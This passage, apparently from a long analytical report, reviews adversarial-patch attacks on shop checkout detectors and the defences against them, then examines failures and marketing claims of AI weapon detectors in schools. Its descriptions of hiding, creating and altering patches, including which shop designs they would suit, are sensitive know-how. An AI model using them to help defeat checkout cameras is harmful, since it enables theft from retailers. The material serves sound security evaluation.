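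Na and colleagues added terms that favour smooth patterns and printable colours. For creating and altering, they also favoured the colours of the wanted product, which any shopper can see on the shelf. In simulation, favouring the product's colours raised the success rate only slightly, from 16.5% to 18% for altering snacks and from 44% to 48% for creating fruit.

In the mock shop, they tested printed patches against YOLOv5 on five products from each dataset, and tried five target labels for the creating and altering attacks. They recorded 150 frames per case, or about five seconds of video, and counted the frames in which the attack worked. The table compares the average results with those from simulations on the same detector.

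| Attack | Snacks, simulated | Snacks, physical | Fruit, simulated | Fruit, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 91% | 69.1% | 91–95% | 77.6% |
| Creating | 33–35% | 24.0% | 45–48% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 18% | 10.1% | 21–23% | 10.2% |

The hiding result is strong, and covering part of the product doesn't seem to explain it. When Na and colleagues put a patch of random noise on one snack and one fruit, the detector still labelled the snack correctly in all but four of the 150 frames and the fruit in all but two. More controls would have helped, because in simulation random noise alone had a success rate of 34% on snacks and 39% on fruit. Each hiding average is also based on only five products.

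Altering is hardest because the patch must lower the real label's score and also raise the score of one chosen label past the threshold, while the rest of the packet still provides evidence for the real product. A hiding patch only needs to push a score below the threshold. The chosen label's score usually starts near zero, and Na and colleagues doubled the weight of the second term because they found it difficult to raise that score enough. Many failed attempts still left the product unrecognised, and a shop that bills only for recognised products would then charge nothing for it.

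The 10% average also hides large differences between labels. The easiest fruit to imitate had an altering success rate of 59.3% in simulation, and the easiest snack reached 52.6%. For the creating attack, the best rates were 100% for fruit and 79% for snacks. The same labels tended to be weak in both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, even though the two detectors work differently, so the cause is more likely to be the products or the training pictures than the design of either network.

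Na and colleagues suspect that the cause is "non-robust features", patterns that help a model tell the training pictures apart but that small changes easily disturb. A simpler possibility is that a small printed square can imitate a product with a distinctive colour more easily than one with a distinctive shape. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

Any cheap product will do for a thief disguising an expensive bottle, so the success rate that matters is the highest one among the cheap labels. If all the easily imitated labels belong to expensive products, the weakness is of no use to a thief.

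The damage also depends on how the checkout combines frames. Suppose the software charges for whichever label is most common over five seconds. A wrong label that appears in 10% of frames would have no effect, but one that appears in 60% would determine the charge every time. An average of 10% across attacks could come from many attacks that never change the bill, or from a few that nearly always do.

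### Without the shop's model

All those patches came from attackers with full access to the detector. Na and colleagues also tested two black-box attacks, but only in simulation. In the first, they made patches using Faster R-CNN and tested them against YOLOv5. In the second, called a shadow attack, they collected the target detector's outputs for many pictures, trained their own copy on those outputs and made patches using the copy. The table gives success rates for snacks and then fruit, using the better of two versions of each patch.

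| Attack | Random noise | Substitute model | Copy trained on the target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 34% / 39% | 50% / 56% | 72% / 65% |
| Creating | 0.3% / 0.6% | 1.3% / 0.8% | 11.6% / 21.0% |
| Altering | 0.1% / 0.8% | 0.5% / 1.3% | 5.8% / 10.4% |

With a substitute model, the creating and altering attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, barely more often than random noise. The hiding attack still worked about half the time, though at least two-thirds of those successes might have happened with any obstruction of the same size. Training on the target model's outputs made all three attacks stronger. For the three weakest labels, the altering attack's success rate reached 13.6% on snacks and 25.6% on fruit.

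The gain from queries is probably smaller than it looks. The copy was a larger version of YOLOv5, which the target also used, whereas the substitute model had a completely different design, so some of the improvement may come from attacking a similar network. Na and colleagues also took their query images from the shop's own dataset and received the target's bounding boxes as well as its labels. A customer usually gets only a list of products and prices, though someone who buys the same checkout system and tests it at home would be in a much better position.

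### A second opinion in the cart

In *X-Detect*, Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) focus mainly on altering attacks, such as a shopper making a bottle of wine register as a carton of milk. They worked on a smart shopping cart whose cameras recognise each item as it goes in. The finished paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024.

Their defence relies on the fact that an attacker optimises a patch for one task and one way of processing the picture. X-Detect identifies the product again under different conditions and raises an alarm if the new label disagrees with the cart's. It uses two separate checks:

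1. The object extraction detector cuts the product out of the picture along its outline and removes the background. It then compares the cut-out with ten reference pictures of every product the shop sells. The comparison uses SIFT, an older technique that finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a letter, and matches them between pictures. The seven best matches vote on the label.
2. The scene processing detector makes several altered copies of the picture by blurring, sharpening or darkening it, adding noise, or slightly changing its style. It runs the cart's own model on each copy, adds up the probabilities and picks the label with the highest total.

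Neither check needs examples of patches, and the shop can add a product by supplying reference pictures. Staff can also look at the evidence, such as lines connecting matching points on the item and a reference picture of wine. This matters when the next step may be to accuse a customer of theft.

Hofman and colleagues fitted a cart with two webcams and trained detectors on 20 supermarket products. They made 17 patches, each designed to make expensive products register as cheap ones. They then recorded 1,700 videos of patched products going into the cart and another 1,700 of products without patches.

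The patches changed the label as intended in 80% of videos when the cart used the detector they were made for. The rate was 74% for retrained detectors of the same design and 28% for detectors of other designs. These rates are far higher than Na and colleagues' 10% for altering, but the test was easier. The attack could target a group of cheap products instead of a single one, and, according to the journal version, the researchers chose patch sizes that had already fooled the original detector.

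The next table covers only videos in which the patch had fooled the cart. The "original detector" is the Faster R-CNN model that the attackers had full access to. The results for other designs are averages.

| Defence | Patches caught, original detector | False alarms, original detector | Patches caught, other designs | False alarms, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object extraction only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
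| Scene processing only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| Both, probabilities added | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| Both, one after the other | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |

Object extraction alone catches nearly every patch, but it would also stop almost one in three harmless items, which no shop would accept. In the last version, the object extraction check runs only if scene processing has raised an alarm. This removes most of the false alarms, but more patches go undetected.

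To succeed, an attacker must fool the detector and avoid an alarm from the combined checks. Against the original detector, a patch works 80% of the time, and the checks miss 8% to 12% of the patches that work. The chance of getting a low price without an alarm therefore falls from 80% to between 6% and 10%. For detectors of other designs, it falls from 28% to between 4% and 7%.

Two older defences did much worse in the same cart. Ad-YOLO, which learns to detect patches as an extra kind of object, caught 13% of them on the original detector. Segment and Complete, which is designed to find and erase patches, caught 40% and raised false alarms on 32% of harmless videos. Both learn from example patches, so they may work less well on unfamiliar ones. Hofman and colleagues adapted the rival systems themselves, and the original developers might have got better results.

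### How much 0% is worth

The paper's summary advertises a false alarm rate of 0%. The test had about 1,700 harmless videos, which is a respectable number. If the true rate were *p* and the videos were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be:

$$(1 - p)^{1700}$$

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.18%, so the result is compatible with any true rate up to roughly that level. At 0.18% per item, a customer who buys 30 items would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, and a busy supermarket might wrongly stop dozens of people a day.

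The videos weren't fully independent, because they showed the same 20 products in the same cart. If an awkward label or a shiny wrapper causes most false alarms, recording the same packet 85 times adds little information. In the extreme case, where each product either always or never causes a false alarm, the test has only 20 independent results, and the true share of products that cause false alarms could be as high as 14%. The real uncertainty lies between these two figures. A supermarket with thousands of products needs a test with many more products.

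The 0% false-alarm rate also depends on which detector the shop uses. With other detectors, the combined checks raised false alarms on 2% to 4% of harmless videos. Hofman and colleagues list these results under an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but harmless videos contain no attack, so only the change of detector can explain the difference. If errors are independent, 45% of customers with 30 items would face at least one false alarm at a rate of 2% per item, and 71% would at a rate of 4%.

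The journal version adds a test on 1,648 ordinary photographs with the newer YOLOv8 detector. The false alarm rate was 5.1% when the checks' probabilities were added and 2.6% when the checks ran one after the other. On a smaller set of photographs, the rates were 15% and 6%. Few of these photographs look like groceries in a cart, so these rates don't predict a shop's false alarm rate, but they are another reason not to assume that the 0% rate will hold elsewhere.

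### An attacker who knows about the checks

Hofman and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, designed to get past the object extraction check, the scene processing check, or both. The first rewarded patches that produced SIFT matches with the cheap product. The second added the blurring, noise and other changes used in the scene processing check to the random conditions in expectation over transformation.

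With X-Detect's real settings, the optimisation failed to produce a working patch. The researchers then optimised patches against easier versions of the defence, for example with less blur and noise. These patches fooled the cart's detector in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the version, but the full defence still caught 90% to 96% of them when it combined both checks.

Some of this resistance has a physical explanation. A patch covers only part of a packet, and the uncovered part still has many points that match the reference pictures of the real product. An attacker might have to cover most of the packaging to change the result of the object extraction check.

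Still, the failed optimisation doesn't rule out a successful patch. SIFT makes many yes-or-no decisions about which points to keep and which ones match, and these give a gradient method little information about how to improve a patch. An attacker could instead use a smoother approximation of SIFT or try many patches without using gradients. Hofman and colleagues write that their results make it impossible to evade X-Detect, but three attacks run by the defence's own designers are far too little evidence for that claim.

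X-Detect also has gaps that an attacker could exploit without a better patch. The tests included only attacks in which the cart's detector still found an object but mislabelled it, so they left out hiding attacks, the most successful kind in the mock shop. A thief who covers a whole product with a cheap product's packaging could get past both checks, because they would give the same label as the cart's detector.

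### Training against patches, and proofs

Another approach is to train the detector to recognise objects despite patches. In *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for people in traffic scenes and found that careless training can teach them to treat an adversarial texture itself as a sign of a person. This can happen when training pictures keep showing such textures on people. After one form of adversarial training, detectors gave false detections on 46.9% of inputs that contained only the texture.

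The InsCAT method pairs each person wearing an adversarial texture with the same person without it, and trains the detector to represent the two similarly. It also trains the detector on the texture alone as an example of "no person". This reduced the false detections to 7.3%. In physical tests, the detector had a false positive rate of 1.8% and an F1 score of 96.6%. F1 combines precision and recall, so a buyer can't tell from it how many people the detector missed.

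InsCAT adds no extra steps when the detector is in use, and it aims to keep the right answer instead of just raising an alarm. X-Detect takes longer for each item but works with an existing detector and needs no example patches. Their false alarm rates can't be compared, because one comes from pedestrian detection and the other from harmless groceries. The evidence for InsCAT in shops is also indirect, because a detector that looks only for people can't mistake them for a cheaper product, while a shop's detector has thousands of labels to confuse. The side effect would still matter in a shop. If a vendor trained its model on patched wine bottles without this precaution, the model might learn that the patch means wine, and someone could then get a stranger charged for wine by putting a sticker on their milk.

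In *TRACE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), the team behind the mock shop, tested a detector there that they had trained to rely less on features that change with a patch's position, angle or brightness. In the five examples they show of hiding attacks on snacks, the ordinary detector missed the product four times, a detector with standard adversarial training missed it once, and TRACE detected it every time. Five examples are too few to estimate a rate. The defence also considerably reduced accuracy on a general benchmark without attacks, where mAP50 fell from 65.8% to 53.8% for YOLOv5 and from 68.1% to 58.0% for YOLOv8.

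Certified patch defences offer a mathematical guarantee, which X-Detect and adversarial training cannot. They prove that, for a particular picture, no single patch up to a stated size could change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position. PatchCleanser, a well-known example for classifiers, covers part of the picture with a blank mask and runs the model, then repeats this with the mask in enough other positions for at least one mask to cover the whole patch. If the model gives the right label under every possible pair of masks, the guarantee holds for that picture. This requires many runs of the model for each frame instead of one, and Na and colleagues warn that this limits how many frames a shop can process. They add that such defences mostly address hiding attacks and have trouble with several patches at once. Masks can also make near-identical packets hard to tell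 apart, because a mask may cover the one word that distinguishes two flavours.

A certified defence also guarantees protection only within its stated limits. *Adversarial Background* describes an attack on person detectors that fills the whole scene with an adversarial texture instead of adding a small patch. Recall fell by 43 points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only small patches, so this result doesn't disprove it, but it shows how little the defence may protect against other attacks. A buyer should ask what patch size a certificate covers and what share of the shop's own product pictures qualify for it.

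### Would a thief bother?

In most shops today, a thief would sooner swap a barcode or leave an item unscanned than use an adversarial patch. None of these studies reports a real thief using one, and a shop that loses money to unscanned items should deal with those first.

The answer changes with the design of the shop, because a patch is useful only if a camera's label affects the bill.

| Shop design | Simpler trick | What a patch could add |
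|---|---|---|
| Barcode scanner with no product recognition | Swap the barcode or skip the scan | Nothing |
| Barcode scanner with a camera that checks the product | Skip the scan out of the camera's view | Could get a swapped barcode past the camera, but only by producing the matching label |
| Camera-only till or cart | Keep the item out of view | Could remove the item from the bill or lower its price |
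| Camera and weight sensor | Swap the contents of a packet | Could lower the price, but only with a label for a product of similar weight |
| Walk-out shop with many cameras | Conceal the item | Little, unless the patch works from several directions |

In the second design, the patch must produce the one label that matches the swapped barcode, which is the hardest form of the altering attack. A hiding patch would work only if the software accepts a barcode when the camera recognises nothing. A shop can prevent this by checking any product that isn't recognised.

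Thieves have the most reason to use a patch at camera-only tills and carts, because there is no barcode to swap. If nothing else registers that an item has gone into the cart, a hiding patch is enough, and hiding worked in about 70% to 80% of frames in the mock shop. A weight sensor removes much of that advantage, because it would detect the extra weight of a hidden item, and a wrong label would have to roughly match the item's weight. A shop that drops its weight sensors to save money therefore loses a defence against patches as well as a way of counting stock.

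Few shoplifters could make a working patch themselves, and in Na and colleagues' simulations, patches made on a different model from the one attacked rarely produced the chosen label. But once one person with the necessary skill and access to the model has made a working patch, others can print it without understanding it, and it may work in every shop that uses the same model. Patches are therefore a bigger concern for a company that supplies identical carts to hundreds of supermarkets than for a single shop with its own system.

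## Weapon detectors in schools: what three vendors promised and what happened

Making a patch that fools a checkout camera takes skill and access to a similar model, but weapon detectors in American schools have failed without any optimised attack. One missed a knife later used in a stabbing, another led armed police to a boy holding a bag of crisps, and a third kept mistaking binders and water bottles for guns. These failures still matter for judging an optimised attack, because an attacker starts from the errors a system already makes.

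The three products use different sensors. Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that senses concealed objects with low-frequency electromagnetic fields. Omnilert's Gun Detect searches video from a school's existing cameras for guns in plain view. Wi-AI, from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint, looks for concealed guns by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals.

### Evolv's claims and the missed knife

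Evolv advertised that people could walk through Express without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets". Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that the company has said one scanner can process up to 3,600 people an hour, nearly ten times as many as a conventional metal detector. Speed was a large part of the appeal for schools, which have to get everyone inside before the first lesson.

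In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission filed its complaint against Evolv in a federal court in Massachusetts. By then, Express was in more than 800 schools across 40 states, and schools made up half of the company's business. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that Express would:

- detect all weapons;
- ignore harmless personal items, even when people left them in their pockets or bags;
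- detect weapons faster and more accurately than metal detectors;
- reduce false alarms;
- cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

In the best-known failure, in October 2022, an Express scanner at a school in New York State missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity. According to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, so it must have been about 25% when the scanner missed the knife.

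At a school with 1,000 students, a false alarm rate of 25% means about 250 false alarms every morning, and a rate of 50% means about 500. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, quotes a Pennsylvania superintendent who described getting 1,000 students through one or two entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. At that pace, a 50% rate would require staff to search about 20 students a minute. They could hardly search properly at that speed, and a hurried search can miss a weapon that the scanner has correctly flagged.

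Gizmodo, citing the complaint, reported that Express scanners also failed to detect an off-duty police officer's gun but flagged a student's lunchbox. They flagged laptops, binders and water bottles too. Laptops are hard for a scanner that relies on size, shape and composition, because they contain a lot of metal and nearly every student has one.

In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives. The FTC's press release describes it as a way to reduce false positives, but this is probably a mistake, since Evolv warned customers to expect more false alarms. It also told them they might need more staff and that the scanners would still miss some knives. It advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. These precautions are sensible, but they make Express more like the metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

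Express does find some weapons. NBC Chicago obtained data from a school district in Rockford, Illinois, which had spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners had detected five knives and repeatedly given false alarms on laptops. A Utah district told KSL that its scanners were an "effective deterrent" and that fewer people had brought weapons to school since they arrived. That may be true, but the number of weapons found can also fall because the scanners miss more of them. To tell which had happened, the district would need another way of finding weapons, such as randomly searching people who had not set off an alarm.

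### A validation that was not independent

A school without its own laboratory has to rely on other people's tests. Evolv could offer a report of tests that the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a US centre for stadium safety, had run on Express. The company promoted the result as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party".

The FTC disputed that description in its second charge. As Ferguson summarises the allegations, Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences, and didn't disclose any of this to customers.

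A manufacturer can reasonably help design a test, because it knows how its machine should be set up. Removing bad results is far more serious. If a scanner finds every gun but misses half the knives, a report that covers only guns can be entirely accurate and still mislead a school whose students are more likely to bring knives. A buyer can't detect the omission from the report alone.

### What the order requires of future claims

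Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. The text attached to FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) forbids the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless they are not misleading and it already has "Competent and Reliable Evidence" for them. Such evidence must meet two conditions:

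1. Qualified people carried out and evaluated the work objectively.
2. Professionals in the field generally accept that the methods used give accurate and reliable results.

Evolv must also have enough good evidence to show that the claim is true when all the relevant and reliable evidence is considered. One favourable test is not enough if other good tests contradict it. Evolv must have this evidence when it makes the claim, and can't wait to gather it until a regulator asks.

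The order requires much stronger evidence than a customer's praise or a demonstration at a trade fair. But it doesn't require Evolv to publish its tests, use an outside laboratory or reach any particular detection rate, and it doesn't mention people who try to evade the scanner. Whether a claim such as "detects knives" needs evidence from tests with such people would depend on what experts in security screening generally accept. An honest test with knives carried in ordinary ways might satisfy the order and still overestimate how many knives the scanner would find on people who had practised evading it.

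The order also let schools cancel their contracts if they had signed them between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after the first. The reason was presumably that schools with that much experience or buying power had a fair chance to discover the scanner's faults themselves.

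All five commissioners voted for the settlement, though one, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the cancellation terms. The FTC had sued under a provision that allows a court to forbid present and future violations but not to order refunds for past ones. Holyoak argued that releasing schools from their contracts amounted to undoing them, a remedy that belongs to a different part of the law. Ferguson supported the settlement in full but placed the cancellation terms "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. He considered them lawful because they only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments and didn't return money schools had already paid. A successful case against a vendor may therefore not get a school's money back.

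Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations. According to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*, the company said the case concerned old marketing materials and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The agency did sue over advertising, and the order neither removes scanners from schools nor imposes a fine. But the FTC also alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity, which is hard to read as anything but a challenge to its effectiveness. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether that allegation was true.

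The order is permanent. Evolv had to submit a sworn compliance report after one year, and it must create records of complaints and advertisements until December 2034. The order has been in force since the judge signed it, although the FTC's website still listed the case as "Pending" in September 2026.

Evolv has kept growing since the case. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In June, its bag scanner received a designation that Express already held under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits sellers' liability after terrorist attacks (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*, 2026). Schools can't learn from the designation what share of knives the scanner finds.

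### The New York subway pilot

The clearest public figures on Express come from the New York subway, where police tried the scanners at 20 stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams told reporters that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect a gun, CBS News reported. The police published nothing for about two months after the pilot. They released a short statement only after repeated requests from journalists, according to City & State (2024).

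The police carried out 2,749 scans, found 12 knives and no guns, and recorded 118 false positives. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police's four-sentence statement left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused to be scanned.

The police reported a false positive rate of 4.29%, or 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans. Counting only the harmless scans gives about 4.3%. This is far below the 50% at the New York school, but even if the scanners found all 12 knives, only 12 of the 130 alarms (about 9%) were correct, and none led to a gun.

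The share of alarms that are true depends on three quantities:

$$\text{share of true alarms} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here *p* is the share of people carrying a weapon, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the rate of true alarms, and the bottom is the rate of all alarms. When weapons are rare, nearly everyone is unarmed, so even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than true ones.

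The next table applies the pilot's false alarm rate to 100,000 people. It generously assumes that the scanner never misses a weapon.

| People carrying a weapon | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 4,257 | 19% |
| 1 in 229 (knives found in the pilot) | 437 | 4,281 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 4,296 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4,300 | 0.2% |
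| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 4,300 | 0.02% |

The scanner performs equally well in every row, and only the number of weapons changes. A vendor could therefore raise the share of true alarms by choosing a pilot site where more people carry knives. A school where almost nobody brings a weapon should expect nearly every alarm to be false, even with a good scanner. If one person in 10,000 is armed, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be true, which is 430 times lower than the rate in the subway.

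False alarms also affect the people who answer them. A guard who has opened 400 bags and found only laptops will probably search the next bag less carefully. The checkpoint may then miss more weapons even though the scanner's detection rate hasn't changed.

The pilot's miss rate is unknown because the police didn't report searching people who had set off no alarm. This also makes it hard to interpret the fact that the scans found no guns. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. At one in 1,000, that chance would still be 6%. Riders could also refuse a scan, and those carrying weapons had the most reason to refuse.

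Adams called the programme "very impressive" in late August, as ArcaMax reported, while the Legal Aid Society called it "objectively a failure". The pilot produced too little data to support either verdict. It averaged about 91 scans a day citywide, and its total was less than one scanner is advertised to handle in an hour. The results give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate among subway riders, but almost no information about whether Express finds guns.

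### Omnilert and the bag of crisps

Omnilert's software looks only for guns that a camera can see. The company says the software can identify a gun before anyone fires a shot, giving a school more time to respond. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software scores objects that look like guns and flags those above a threshold for Omnilert's monitoring staff to review. If the staff can't rule out a weapon, they send the images to the school's security officials, who decide whether to involve the police.

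Baltimore County in Maryland introduced the system in 2023 and had extended it to all 165 of its public schools by the following spring. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issued its alert |
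| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The district's reviewers had recognised the mistake within two minutes, but police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. In a lawsuit, Allen and three friends allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then forced all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them. They also allege that one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after finding no weapon (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

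Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and published a report in November 2025, which the Banner quotes at length. The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in could make a user overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

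Investigators also couldn't confirm that staff had received the training the district described, because nobody could produce attendance records. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and training executive staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners.

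The inspector general found that the alert was triggered by the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond the fingers near the hip, and rejected the popular account that the software had mistaken a blue crisp packet for a gun. This suggests that the software had learned to associate guns with a way of holding things. That is a weak defence of the software, because students routinely hold phones and snacks near their hips, and a detector for schools has to cope with that.

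Allen's family suspected racial bias because Allen is Black. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. But a model that never receives a person's race can still make more errors on dark hands, or in a poorly lit school, if its training images included few examples of either. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a better test, but a single incident can't show whether race made a difference here.

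### How many of Omnilert's alerts were real?

The inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags required a police call.

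The students' lawyers cite the same investigation to allege that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this claim goes further than the findings. Some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and a detector should arguably flag a realistic toy gun. Even so, real guns could have been only a tiny share of what staff looked at.

The rarity of weapons explains much of this, as it did in the subway. The inspector general counted about 9,500 cameras. If the software checked one frame a second and each camera caused just one false alarm a year, the false alarm rate per frame would be about three in 100 million, but the district would get about 26 false alarms a day. A vendor could truthfully quote the rate per frame without mentioning the daily total.

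The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that the object was a gun, according to International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026). If so, the score deserved little weight, because so few alerts involve real guns that most high scores could easily belong to harmless objects. Showing staff a 90% score without the system's record of past alerts may make them overconfident.

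Omnilert said the system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for people to check. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image had made it look like a gun. Allen disagreed that it looked like one after police showed him the picture. The company's argument is reasonable up to a point, since people did check the image and reach the right answer. But Omnilert's own staff had looked at it first and forwarded it. If the design depends on human review, a buyer needs error rates for the whole process, including the monitoring staff and the messages that reach a principal's phone.

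On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school system and several school and police officials. They seek damages and a court order barring the district and police from using Omnilert until adequate procedures and training are in place. The court has not ruled on their allegations, which include negligence and unreasonable search. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) quotes Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, who expects the students' lawyers will have to prove a direct link between the product and the harm. Gilman adds that mistakes by school staff and police "don't necessarily erase" any negligence by the company.

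### The gun that the cameras missed

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, Omnilert's system had missed a real gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fatally shot 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company responsible for installing and maintaining the system. According to Matthews, the student alleges that the system was running but didn't identify the handgun before the first shots. The student also alleges that Omnilert didn't make clear how much the product depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has established these claims.

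Camera position limits what the software receives. A gun in a bag or under a jacket doesn't appear in the image. Once someone draws it, a wall, another person or the shooter's own body may hide it from the nearest camera. Even with a clear view, distance reduces detail. An object's width and height in the image both halve when its distance doubles, so a gun that covers 1,600 pixels at five metres covers only 100 at twenty. It can cover even fewer if it is turned away from the camera.

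The remedy depends on which of these happened. If a camera recorded the gun but the software scored it too low, a lower threshold or a better model might have caught it. If no camera had a usable view, no software change could have helped, and the school would have needed cameras in other places. Testing the installed cameras with a replica gun at different positions and angles could have revealed such gaps in advance.

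A system that detects only visible guns can also be too slow, because it can't raise an alarm until the gun comes out. To deliver the advertised benefit, the software and the reviewers must both act before the first shot. At Kenwood, the district's review took one to two minutes, which is very slow once someone has drawn a gun, even if it is quick for checking a blurry picture.

Baltimore County could have avoided the Kenwood alert with a higher threshold, but that would also make the software more likely to miss a small or half-hidden gun. Neither incident shows how often the system raises false alarms or misses guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions an AI system that identified six real firearms in one district, but calculating its detection rate would also require the number of guns it missed.

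### CurvePoint's trial at Hempfield

CurvePoint's system is meant to find a gun before anyone draws it. The company grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, where its chief scientist, Dong Huang, had worked on the technology for eight years. Small sensors near a school's entrances measure how people and objects change the path of radio waves, and a model looks for patterns that it associates with weapons. The system can alert staff by text, email or dashboard. It needs no camera, and students don't have to stop.

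In December 2025, CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, told Reese that Wi-AI had identified concealed weapons in laboratory tests with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate. The company had trained it on handguns and long guns but not yet on knives. It hadn't tested home-made or 3D-printed guns, though Smith was confident the system would find them if they had a similar size and shape. He also acknowledged that some weapons in schools, and some ways of hiding them, might fall outside the model's training.

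That account was franker than most vendors give, but the 95% figure is ambiguous. Smith may have meant that the system found 95% of the guns, or that it was right in 95% of all tests. If half of the tests involved a gun, the second reading would imply a detection rate of 94%, so the difference would be small. The difference would be much larger in a school, where guns are rare. If one student in 10,000 carried a gun, a system that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time while missing every gun.

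Even if the system had performed as well as it did in the laboratory, it would have been difficult to use in a school. With a 4% false positive rate, a school with 1,000 students would have about 40 false alarms every morning. If one student in 10,000 were armed, an armed student would arrive once every ten school days on average, and there would be about 400 false alarms in that time.

CurvePoint installed sensors for its Wi-AI system at five doorways of Hempfield Area High School, near Pittsburgh, as part of a pilot planned for 15 districts. The school hoped that 95% accuracy would let it make Wi-AI its main security system. By November 2026, the school had switched the system off because the model kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. Superintendent Mark Holtzman told a local television station, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," according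 to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

Holtzman gave no exact figure, but if the remark referred to the share of all students that the system judged correctly, "not near 95%" implies a false alarm rate well above 5%. This is because hardly any students carry guns, so almost all of the system's errors would be false alarms. The remark is little help in estimating how many guns the system would have found, and a school trial is unlikely to show that unless somebody deliberately carries test weapons through the door.

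Smith replied that Hempfield had been a site for testing and evaluation "rather than an operational deployment", and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The company no longer supports any operational deployments and has no date for one. Describing Hempfield as a test site is largely fair. CurvePoint had said from the start that districts would sign full contracts only if the system met certain performance targets, and Hempfield will get its money back because the programme never fully launched. The environmental explanation is also plausible, since radio waves reflect off walls, lockers and crowds, which differ between a laboratory and a school entrance, but the product was made for school entrances.

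Hempfield fared better than many of Evolv's customers because it tried the system before relying on it, kept using its walk-through metal detectors and could leave without a loss. Schools that signed multi-year contracts for Express had to wait for a federal settlement before they could cancel, and only some of them qualified.

### Where an attacker would start

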